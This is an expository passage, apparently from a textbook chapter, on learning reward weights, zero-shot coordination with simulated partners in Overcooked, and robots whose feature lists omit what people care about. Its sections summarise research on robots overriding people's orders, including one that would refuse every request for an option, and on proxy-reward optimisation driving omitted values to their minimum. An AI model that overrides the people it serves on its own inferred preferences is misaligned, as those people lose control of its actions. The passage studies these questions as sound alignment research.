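The problems already solved limit how much a policy can be worth at other values of λ. A's speed of 10 is the highest possible, as is C's care of 10, so no policy can be worth more than 10 at λ = 1/2. Solving λ = 1/2 then shows that speed and care can't add up to more than 13. Within these limits, the most valuable combination at λ = 4/11 is speed 3 and care 10, worth 7.45. No policy achieves that combination, but the robot has to solve λ = 4/11 to find that out.

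Checking the corners is enough because the gap between the best possible value and the best known value is largest at a corner. Between two corners, the best known value is a straight line, while the best possible value is the maximum of many straight lines, so it curves upwards or stays straight. Hsien-Te Cheng proved the corner result in 1988 for a related problem, planning when the state is partly hidden.

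When SFOLS finishes, its policies form a coverage set, and generalised policy improvement gives optimal behaviour for every weight vector. This guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy each time. If each policy is only within ε of optimal, the finished set is also within ε of optimal for every weight vector.

Stopping early has a bounded cost. Let ε be the most that anyone in the family would lose by using the best single policy in the incomplete set. Alegre and colleagues prove that, with generalised policy improvement, the loss for any weights w is at most

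min{ ε, (2 / (1 − γ)) φ_max d },

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list at any step, and d is the largest distance from any weight vector in the family to the nearest one that the robot has solved. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the second term is 2, in a task where no policy can be worth more than 10. In the table example, a robot that stopped after finding A and C would cost nobody more than 1.5.

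The tests included Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. With generalised policy improvement, SFOLS behaved optimally for all weights after learning three policies, but without it SFOLS needed 13 iterations. In a simulated robot-arm task with four features, SFOLS solved the problem after five iterations. Training on random weights, which designers also use to create varied training partners, had still not matched that result after 15 more iterations.

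### Why the number of policies grows

The number of policies in a coverage set and the number of corner weights often grow exponentially with the number of features. Brantley and colleagues note that an exact description of everything the robot can achieve may grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead, so they store only the furthest point in each of a fixed list of directions.

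To see how quickly the policies multiply, suppose a robot has 30 unrelated chores and two ways to do each, and the weights can be positive or negative. For each chore, a plane separates the weights that favour one way from those that favour the other. If the 30 planes have no special alignment, they divide the space of weights into the following numbers of regions.

| Features | Regions, each with its own best policy |
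|---|---|
| 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 872 |
| 5 | 55,682 |
| 10 | About 33 million |

However, the robot doesn't have to learn 33 million policies. If the way it does one chore has no effect on the others, it can use the successor features of a single policy to find the best way of doing each chore for any weights. Most tasks lack this independence, but combining policies can still take fewer resources than storing every one.

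### The Option Keyboard Basis

In generalised policy improvement, the robot uses the person's weights in every state. The option keyboard, an earlier method, lets it use different weights in different states. A second policy, called a meta-policy, chooses the weights for combining the known policies in each state, much as a pianist combines keys into chords.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, the Option Keyboard Basis, for choosing which policies to learn. The method starts with one policy and trains the meta-policy on a series of corner weights. It then checks whether any action would do better than the one the meta-policy chooses. If one would, and the meta-policy is fully trained, the known policies cannot produce optimal behaviour for those weights, so the robot learns a new policy for them. This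 repeats until no such weights remain.

The finished method is optimal for every weight vector in the family and never needs more base policies than a coverage set contains. It often needs fewer, but if every policy in the coverage set takes the robot down a different corridor, the robot has to learn them all.

Alegre and colleagues compared the method with SFOLS on three tasks with linear rewards:

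- In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, which makes three features.
- In Highway, the three features are a car's speed, whether it is in the rightmost lane, and whether it changes lanes.
- In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm moves a block, and the features are its distances from two, four, six or eight target locations.

The Option Keyboard Basis outperformed SFOLS for the same number of base policies. In Minecart, it was nearly optimal with two or three base policies. In FetchPickAndPlace, its lead grew with the number of features. Both methods were allowed the same number of interactions with the environment, although the Option Keyboard Basis used half of them for the meta-policy. The researchers ran the meta-policy's training loop for five rounds instead of to completion, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover these results.

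One highway run shows how the method combines policies. The person wanted the car to drive fast and keep to the right, but other cars occupied the rightmost lane. For the first ten steps, the car followed a policy that accelerated. It then switched to one that moved into the right lane, and ten steps later it returned to the first policy and sped up again.

The method can also handle some rewards outside the linear family if, in each state, at least one policy in the coverage set would take the best action. In a fourth task, Item Collection, the robot had one feature for each of two kinds of item and had to collect every item of one kind before touching the other. The Option Keyboard Basis learned this task faster than an earlier method that also combined policies, while a standard algorithm that learned from scratch failed.

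Changing the weights during a run can even produce D, which no weights would select if the robot had to choose among all four ways in one step. Suppose again that stacking the plates leads to A or B, and picking up a single plate leads to C or D. If the meta-policy first puts all the weight on care, the robot picks up a single plate. If it then puts all the weight on speed, the robot chooses D over C. Alegre and colleagues prove more generally that the method cannot solve some non-linear tasks, even if it starts with a full coverage set.

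### A single network for all weights

Another approach is to train one neural network that takes the weights as an input. For example, a universal successor feature approximator estimates ψ(s, a, w), the successor features of the best policy for w. The designer doesn't need a separate network for each policy, and the robot can respond to weights that weren't used in training. The Option Keyboard Basis uses such a network to store its base policies, but it still selects the weights to train on and checks for gaps.

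Without those checks, the robot relies on the network to generalise correctly. This is hardest near the borders between regions, where the right behaviour changes suddenly but a network's output tends to change gradually. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* says there are few guarantees that varying the input weights will produce the full range of useful policies. It proposes a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, for which the best average feature totals are unique and change gradually with the weights. Under this rule, the robot in the table example would move from C to B through mixtures of the two instead of switching at λ = 4/11. However, the rule would no longer model the person's preferences as a weighted sum, and because it applies to averages, it would still not choose D for someone who judges each run separately.

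## Sampling weights to simulate people with different preferences

A designer who can compute a good policy for any weight vector can also use weights to simulate people. The designer draws many weight vectors, trains a simulated person for each one, and has the robot practise with all these simulated people before it interacts with real people.

### Cooperating with a stranger

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with an unfamiliar partner without training together first. Game-playing agents usually learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with partners that are learning alongside them. In a cooperative game, these agents tend to settle on arbitrary conventions, such as who goes first through a narrow gap, and then fail with anyone who has different habits.

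Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, first trains several pairs of agents from different random starting points and keeps some earlier, less skilled versions of each. It then trains one adaptive agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. Later methods add a bonus for variety within the pool. But all the agents in these pools learn from the task's own reward, so the adaptive agent never practises with a partner whose preferences differ from that reward.

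*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) shows how this fails in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, a soup made of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so every agent in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the adaptive agent added onions and ruined it.

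### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives the two players different rewards. One player, with policy π_a, maximises the task reward R_t. The other, with policy π_w, stands for a person and maximises a hidden reward R_w that the first player cannot see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing policy alone:

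J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π′ | R_w) and J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π′, π_w | R_t) for every policy π′,

where J( · | R) is the expected discounted total of reward R.

The hidden reward is a weighted sum of features that record events in the game, with a limit on the size of each weight. In practice, the designers wrote a short list of possible values for each weight. These are five of the eleven lists for Distant Tomato:

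| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 |
| Adding an ingredient that makes a pot worthless | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Earning the task's own points | 0, 1 |

The eleven lists allow 34,992 combinations, including simulated people who enjoy ruining soup. The method samples only a few of them:

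1. Draw 36 weight vectors at random.
2. For each, train the two players together and keep the one with the hidden reward.
3. Select 18 of these 36 policies for the variety of their behaviour.
4. Add 18 policies trained on the task reward.
5. Train one adaptive agent to maximise the task reward with partners drawn at random from the resulting pool of 36.

The selection in step 3 is useful because different weight vectors often lead to nearly the same policy. Yu and colleagues count how often each event happens, on average, when a simulated person plays with its training partner. These counts are feature expectations without discounting. If N_k(i) is the count of event k for policy i, the diversity of a set of policies is the total over all pairs i and j of

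Σ c_k |N_k(i) − N_k(j)|,

where the sum runs over the events and c_k is one divided by the largest count of event k. The selection starts with a random policy and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the total most.

This measure favours extremes and can even favour duplicates. Suppose the set contains three policies that take 0, 10 and 10 tomatoes. Before scaling, another policy that takes 0 tomatoes adds 20 to the total, while one that takes 5 adds only 15.

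The adaptive agent has a memory, so it can adjust to its partner during a game, but it learns to maximise the task's reward and not the partner's. It helps a tomato lover make tomato soup because doing so earns more task reward when playing with that partner. If someone would rather leave the soup on the counter, the agent is still rewarded for delivering it. The partners' hidden rewards make their behaviour more varied, but the agent has no incentive to satisfy those rewards for their own sake.

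### Any policy has a hidden reward

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy a person might follow, some hidden reward makes that policy part of a Nash equilibrium. They first find the best response, which is the partner policy that earns the most task reward alongside the person's policy. They then treat the partner as part of the environment, which leaves a problem with one decision-maker, and build a reward from the person's action probabilities, much as Cao and colleagues do. In the proof, players get a small bonus for unpredictability. Without it, the result would be trivial, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere would work.

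A second theorem covers a whole population: for any distribution of human policies and any margin ε, there is a distribution of hidden rewards such that an agent trained on it scores within ε of the best possible average. The proof approximates every policy with one from a finite set and gives each policy in that set its own reward. It does not show which distribution a designer should use.

These results require a separate reward for every state and action, so they do not carry over to a linear family with six or eleven weights. For example, in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a narrow loop and have to agree on a direction. None of the listed events depends on the direction, so no choice of weights can express a preference for going clockwise, although self-play may settle on clockwise by chance.

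Even the general theorems cover only non-adaptive people, whose actions depend on the current state of the game. They don't cover someone who gradually learns a partner's habits, or who gets annoyed and stops cooperating, unless the state records the relevant history.

### Tests with scripts and people

Yu and colleagues compared their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, with three others that trained every partner on the task reward. All the methods used pools of 36 partners. The first test used partners that imitated recorded human play in three kitchens without tomatoes. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored slightly higher than the others in one kitchen and within 5 points of the best of them in the other two. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to the imitators, which reproduced only a narrow range of human play.

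The second test used scripted partners with strong habits. The table shows average scores for four of the eleven combinations of kitchen and script.

| Kitchen and partner's habit | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, does this half the time and otherwise delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
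| Counter Circuit, leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Coordination Ring, leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 277.9 points with the tomato-only partner, or about 14 soups a game, compared with about one for the other methods. It had the highest average in nine of the eleven combinations. The scripted partners were not in its pool, but its largest gain came from a preference that its designers had anticipated, since they had listed tomatoes among the features and allowed large positive weights on them.

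Sixty volunteers then played, 12 in each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. They first played freely and ranked the agents. They preferred Hidden-Utility Self-Play in four kitchens and Maximum Entropy Population in the fifth, Coordination Ring.

The volunteers were then asked to score as highly as they could. Hidden-Utility Self-Play was clearly ahead in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it scored about 157 points and the next-best method scored 136, a difference of about one soup. In Many Orders, it scored about 383 and the next-best method scored 324. The methods differed little in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring.

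In Distant Tomato, where its gain with the scripts had been largest, the agent averaged 319, slightly below the other agents' 322 to 336. Onion soup is the better strategy there, so people trying to score highly have less reason to use tomatoes. When they did use them, the agent was the only one that added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot, 1.4 times a game on average, and it made about half as many wrong additions as the others. Sampling preferences therefore helps most when people act on preferences that differ from the task's reward.

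Yu and colleagues also varied the pool, again using the partners that imitated human play. These scores are averages over the two starting positions.

| Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 selected policies and 18 trained on the task reward | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| All 36 sampled policies and 18 trained on the task reward | 260 | 139 | 84 |
| All 36 sampled policies only | 264 | 158 | 97 |

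Leaving out the selection step made results worse in two of the three kitchens. The researchers conclude that duplicates harm the adaptive agent. But the pool in the last row is also unselected, and it did better than the one in the middle row in all three kitchens, so duplicates alone cannot explain the drop. The size of the pool or the mix of policies may matter too.

### Sampled people as a test

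Sampled weights can also supply the partners for an exam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, use them to compare training methods, and make several changes to keep the simulated partners reasonable:

- The task reward always counts for something, which discourages sabotage.
- At most three events can have non-zero weights, so each partner has a few clear preferences.
- A candidate is dropped if it and its best response cannot deliver a single soup.

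They then select partners by the diversity of their best responses, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. For example, a cook who only fills pots with onions and one who only fills them with tomatoes both need someone to bring dishes and deliver the soup. Testing an agent with both would reveal little more than testing it with one.

To measure this diversity, Wang and colleagues count the events that each best response causes and put the counts in a vector θ. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix K with entries

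K_ij = θ_i · θ_j.

For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.36 if θ₁ · θ₂ = 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. Any set with two identical best responses scores 0, so this measure does not reward duplicates, whereas the pairwise total can. But every set with more partners than types of event also scores 0, so the measure cannot compare sets that large.

For each kitchen, the researchers trained up to 194 candidate partners and chose up to 30 of them. They also included earlier versions of the chosen candidates that scored about half as much, to represent less skilled players. An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the score of that partner's best response, so that easy partners don't dominate the average.

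The researchers checked the test against people by having 145 participants play with agents from several training methods in two kitchens. They ranked five of the methods by their scores with people and with other test partners, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights (ZSC-Eval) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
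| Imitators of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Sampled partners did at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens. This is encouraging, but the test was small, covering only five methods in two kitchens. With five methods, a correlation of 0.90 means one neighbouring pair in the ranking swapped places. The result also shows only that sampled partners and people favour similar training methods, which could be true even if they play quite differently.

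The benchmark may favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play because the method builds its training pool in much the same way as Wang and colleagues build their test partners, as they acknowledge. It came first in 48% of the benchmark's rankings in Overcooked, ahead of Maximum Entropy Population with 30%. With human partners, it came first of five in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring.

### Ways of drawing the weights

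Independent random draws can leave gaps. If a designer draws ten values for a weight, the chance that none falls in any given tenth of its range is 35%. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, compared four ways of choosing ten weight vectors for six features, with each weight between 0 and 10:

- Random draws choose every weight independently.
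- Stratified draws divide each weight's range into ten equal parts, take one value from each part, and combine the values for different weights at random.
- A surrogate network, trained on 41 earlier results, predicts how well agents would score with given weights. The designer keeps the ten most promising of 1,000 random vectors.
- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the same 41 results and the game's code and proposes ten vectors that should be both varied and effective.

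For each weight vector, Powell and colleagues trained a population of partners and a best response to that population. The ten best responses formed an ensemble, which took whichever action most of its members chose. The baseline used the same training method, Trajectory Diversity, with one fixed weight vector. They tested it as a single agent and as an ensemble of ten. The table shows the task reward with unfamiliar partners.

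| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, stratified weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ensemble, surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ensemble, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble, fixed weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Single agent, fixed weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Single agent, Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

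The results do not show how Hidden-Utility Self-Play's way of drawing weights compares with the others, because nobody tested an ensemble of its agents. In the Random3 kitchen, stratified weights scored five times as high as Hidden-Utility Self-Play, but the two methods differed in both the weights and the number of agents that voted on each action. Voting raised the baseline from 20.6 to 67.4 with no change to its weights. Among single agents, Hidden-Utility Self-Play was about level with the baseline in all three kitchens.

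Comparisons between the ensembles are more informative. In every kitchen, varying the weights helped, even with random draws, and stratified draws did better than random ones. A wider spread of weights was not always better. The surrogate network covered only 63% of each weight's range on average, compared with 97% for stratified draws and 92% for random ones, yet it had the highest score in two kitchens. It may have helped by avoiding weights that produce incompetent agents. In Random3, three of the ten randomly drawn weight vectors led to very poor policies.

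These experiments also do not closely model people. The partners were agents trained to pursue the same deliveries, with the weights providing extra guidance during training. No weight could be negative, so the weights could not represent dislikes.

### Training methods in 2026

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent trained with every partner in a varied pool tends to become a generalist that does tolerably well with everyone but hardly adapts. They create partners by drawing random weights, group those that play well together, and train a specialist for each group. During a game, their system predicts the partner's intentions and picks the specialist for the best-fitting group.

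In Overcooked, this method matched or beat a single adaptive agent in six of seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In Counter Circuit, the advantage grew as the pool increased from 5 partners to 75. The test partners were also generated from random weights, and no people took part.

Other researchers use sampled weights only for testing. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train with partners produced by a generative model, which learns from recorded games and can then produce new styles of play. For one test, in a cooking game called Burrito, they list nine behaviours, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients, in three groups of three. Within each group, a partner likes or dislikes each behaviour, which gives eight combinations per group and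 24 candidates in all. They select 12 of these candidates by the diversity of their best responses.

Their agent scored highest with the sampled partners in all four kitchens. In the most open kitchen, it averaged 249.0, while the best rival averaged 165.5. In this study, the same agent also did best with people. The 66 participants played with it and two rivals, scored highest with it, and ranked it first most often.

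An agent can also learn to work with people without practising with partners whose preferences are sampled. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train partners on the task reward alone, but across many automatically generated kitchens. With 73 human participants, their agent scored significantly higher than five alternatives in two kitchens it had not seen in training. The alternatives did not include Hidden-Utility Self-Play, so the experiment does not show whether varied kitchens are more useful than varied preferences.

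Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of a pool by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its policies. In each state, this is the entropy of the pool's average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies. It has the same form as the information gain used to choose questions, and it measures how much an action reveals about which partner took it. Their pool averaged 0.30, lower than the 0.43 of a rival method designed to produce different conventions, yet their agent did better with people. This suggests that variety in a pool helps only if it prepares the agent for the partners it will meet.

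### How sampled people differ from real ones

The simulated people differ from real ones, partly because their preferences come from the designer's lists. Wang and colleagues note that the events need careful work by hand, are hard to list exhaustively, and may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet. Uniform draws from the lists also don't reflect how common each preference is. In the Distant Tomato lists, a simulated person is as likely to enjoy ruining a pot as to be indifferent to it, which is presumably untrue of real cooks.

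Second, the simulated people are more single-minded than real players, who make mistakes, improve and change their minds. Each simulated person trains for millions of steps to maximise its hidden reward and then stops learning. Including half-trained versions adds less skilled partners, but an agent whose training stopped early may not make the same mistakes as a human beginner.

Third, some reasonable behaviour, such as method D in the table-clearing example, is not the best policy for any weights. If a designer simulated people by drawing λ uniformly, about 33% of the simulated people would choose A, 30% B and 36% C, and none would choose D.

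However, a pool can be useful without matching real people closely. If the best response to a person's habits is also the best response to some simulated partner's, the agent can learn it from that partner, even if the two have different motives. This is a good reason to judge a pool by the best responses to its partners. The most serious omissions are therefore people who need a kind of help that no simulated partner needed.

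A designer could make the mix of preferences more realistic by drawing the weights from a posterior fitted to human behaviour. Yu and colleagues suggest using a distribution of reward functions extracted from human data, mainly to reduce the computation needed for a diverse pool. However, the method would then lose one of its main attractions, which is that it needs no data from people.

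## When the family leaves out something people care about

A robot can only learn weights for the features its designer listed. If the person cares about something else, the robot attributes their behaviour to the listed features. The person's honest answers can then make the robot behave worse.

### A preference the robot cannot represent

Suppose the person in the table-clearing example wants speed and quiet and is indifferent to care. Method A is noisy and the others are quiet. The true value of each method is its speed minus its noise.

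| Way of clearing | Speed | Care | Noise | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 3 |

The robot's family of reward functions includes only speed and care. It starts with λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely, so the mean of λ is 0.5 and the robot chooses B, which happens to be the best option. The person then says that they prefer B to A, because A is noisy. The robot can attribute this preference only to B being more careful, so the mean of λ falls to 0.316 and the robot switches from B to C. The person's truthful answer has reduced the value they get from the robot from 7 to 0.

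If the robot asked one more question, comparing B with C, the person would almost certainly prefer B. That answer would raise the mean to 0.527, and the robot would choose B again. But further questions about these four ways might not reveal that the family leaves something out, because any λ between 0.5 and about 0.517 ranks them in the person's order (B, D, A, C). If somebody then invented a quiet version of A, it would be worth 10 to the person, but the robot would score it at about 5, the same as the noisy version, and would keep using B.

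A posterior compares the candidates with one another and assumes that one of them is right. Its probabilities always sum to one, so some candidates can look probable even if all of them predict the person badly. For example, suppose two versions of B differ only in noise. Every λ assigns them the same reward and so predicts that the person will choose each half the time. If the person picks the quieter one ten times out of ten, every λ gave that result the same probability, less than 1 in 1,000, so the posterior does not change.

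*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a physical version of the problem. A person pushes a robot arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the arm a little nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Inverse reward design helped in Lavaland because the robot could observe that lava was unfamiliar, but this robot measures nothing that could reveal the missing preference.

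### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

A robot that simply follows orders can't misread the reasons for them, but it carries out the person's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that infers preferences. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to take it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights. Each step is independent of the next, so the robot doesn't have to plan ahead.

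Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the posterior mean of the weights does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The first robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far, including the latest. Obeying is one of its options, so its expected reward is never lower than if it obeyed. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. For example, if someone who usually wants B asks for A by mistake, the first robot can still choose B.

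As the robot learns the true weights, it comes to follow only optimal orders. It eventually gains most from disobeying people who make many mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them.

The guarantee depends on the robot having the right features and prior, because the average is over the robot's own model of the person. A robot that infers weights will follow an order only if it is best for some weights in its family. In the table example, no weights on speed and care make D the best way, so the robot would refuse every request for D, however good the person's reasons.

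### Too few features and too many

Milli and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong feature list in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the true weights and the feature scores from a standard normal distribution. Their rationality parameter is the inverse of the β used here, so their setting of 2 corresponds to β = 0.5. The robot had no prior and used the weights that made the orders most probable.

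When the robot's model had extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct ones, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. It eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct features, because it could learn that the extra features had zero weight. When the model was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than if it had followed every order.

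Geometry helps to explain the difference. Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores can ever be best, so an order to take any of the other eight looks like a mistake whatever the weight. With nine or more features and random scores, each action is best for some weights, so the robot can interpret any single order as sensible. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features, although this gives the robot more weights to learn.

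They also propose testing for missing features by checking whether the robot refuses its first order. They prove that a robot using the most probable weights, with a generous limit on the length of the weight vector, obeys its first order whenever any weights would make that order best. A refusal is therefore a warning that the robot's model may lack a feature the person cares about.

1. The robot obeys its first ten orders.
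2. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed.
3. If it would have refused more than a small share of them, it continues to obey every order.
4. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of the weights.

In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the test can miss small omissions. If the robot's model includes nine of the ten features, each of the ten actions is still best for some weights, so the robot would never refuse a first order.

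### Checking whether any weights fit

A robot can also look for missing features by estimating how well its best explanation fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by treating β as unknown. Their robot keeps a joint posterior over β and the weights:

P(w, β | x) ∝ P(x | w, β) P(w, β),

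where x is the trajectory that the person demonstrated. The weight vectors all have length 1, which fixes their scale.

If some weights explain the demonstration well, the posterior favours those weights and a high β. If none do, the person's behaviour looks random under every choice of weights, and the posterior favours a low β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely whatever the weights, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about them. A robot with low confidence therefore learns little, and it can also stop and ask the person what they meant.

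In the first of three studies, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | Robot had the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
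| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence, from some demonstrations, that the laptop was what mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The last task was hard because the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. Lowering the cup immediately scored best, but most people lowered it gradually, and the robot treated this as error.

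For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2η(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and η is the weight on the person's effort. If someone shoves the arm sideways and it dips slightly, a light downward push would have lowered it just as far. The shove was an inefficient way to ask for a lower path, so β̂ is small and the robot hardly changes its weights.

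In the second study, another 12 people each corrected the arm, which didn't learn from their corrections. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. The researchers used these results to calibrate the method, then had 12 people correct a robot that learned as they pushed. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour with an estimated β than with a fixed one. When it had the feature, the two versions performed about equally. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They didn't think the robot understood the task any better, as one would expect from a method that only stops it from learning the wrong thing.

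The method mainly fails to detect preferences that the listed features can imitate. In the third task, keeping the cup away from one's body often also kept it away from the laptop. The noisy table-clearing example has the same problem. Suppose the person compares each pair of ways to clear the table many times, with a true β of 1. The best fit within the robot's family is λ ≈ 0.51 and β ≈ 7, so the robot would conclude that this person values speed and care almost equally and chooses very consistently.

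Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this is more likely with more expressive families, because some candidate can usually fit any one demonstration. They recommend collecting more varied evidence, because a wrong candidate is unlikely to fit all of it. A low β is also ambiguous, since it can result from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people choose.

### Optimising an incomplete list

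The harm from an omission depends on what the robot can do to the feature its designer left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with L attributes, where the person would like more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. The robot gets a fixed reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing that reward as far as it can.

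If the robot's changes converge to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute it is rewarded for.

Leaving out an attribute that a person cares about does not always hurt them. If attributes trade off one for one and every unit is worth the same, moving resources between them does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided the omitted attribute has a sufficiently low minimum, the loss can be made arbitrarily large for every incomplete reward exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because the hundredth unit of one thing is worth less than the last remaining unit of another.

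Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system is rewarded only for revenue and quality, it could raise both while the other two fall. At first the incomplete reward would appear to work, because the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The total then drops to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

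Uncertainty about the weights does not prevent this, because a robot that plans with the posterior mean still optimises a function of only the listed features. That function stops changing once the posterior settles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. But it is hard to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the reward, each time including the attributes that would currently benefit them most per unit of resources. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, the person keeps gaining until the most valuable attributes are about equally worth improving. With both remedies together, rewarding only the most and least valuable attributes at each update is enough to reach the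 best possible state.

Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mostly agreed that the problem was important, but the NeurIPS meta-review mentions doubts about how far the paper's results apply to real systems. In practice, companies revise their objectives, and few systems optimise anything without limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed reward safe. Their reward functions score only outcomes, and they prove that the number of bits of information about the true reward must be at least

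(1/p) × KL(V†, V₀).

Here p is the highest average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. V† is the lowest acceptable value. V₀ is roughly the value of optimising a reward unrelated to what people want, with an allowance for its variability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability V₀.

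With V† = 0.5 and V₀ = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. Ten weights stored with 32 bits each supply only 320 bits, plus whatever information the choice of features conveys. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to give useful information about a great many of them.

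The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but feature families are meant to allow that kind of generalisation. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would often still be tiny. But if a few broad features capture what people want, and a capable agent can usually reach some outcome in each group, p is large and the bound requires very little. The result is therefore most worrying for people who already doubt that a short list of features is adequate.

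### Why uncertainty can make a robot accept shutdown

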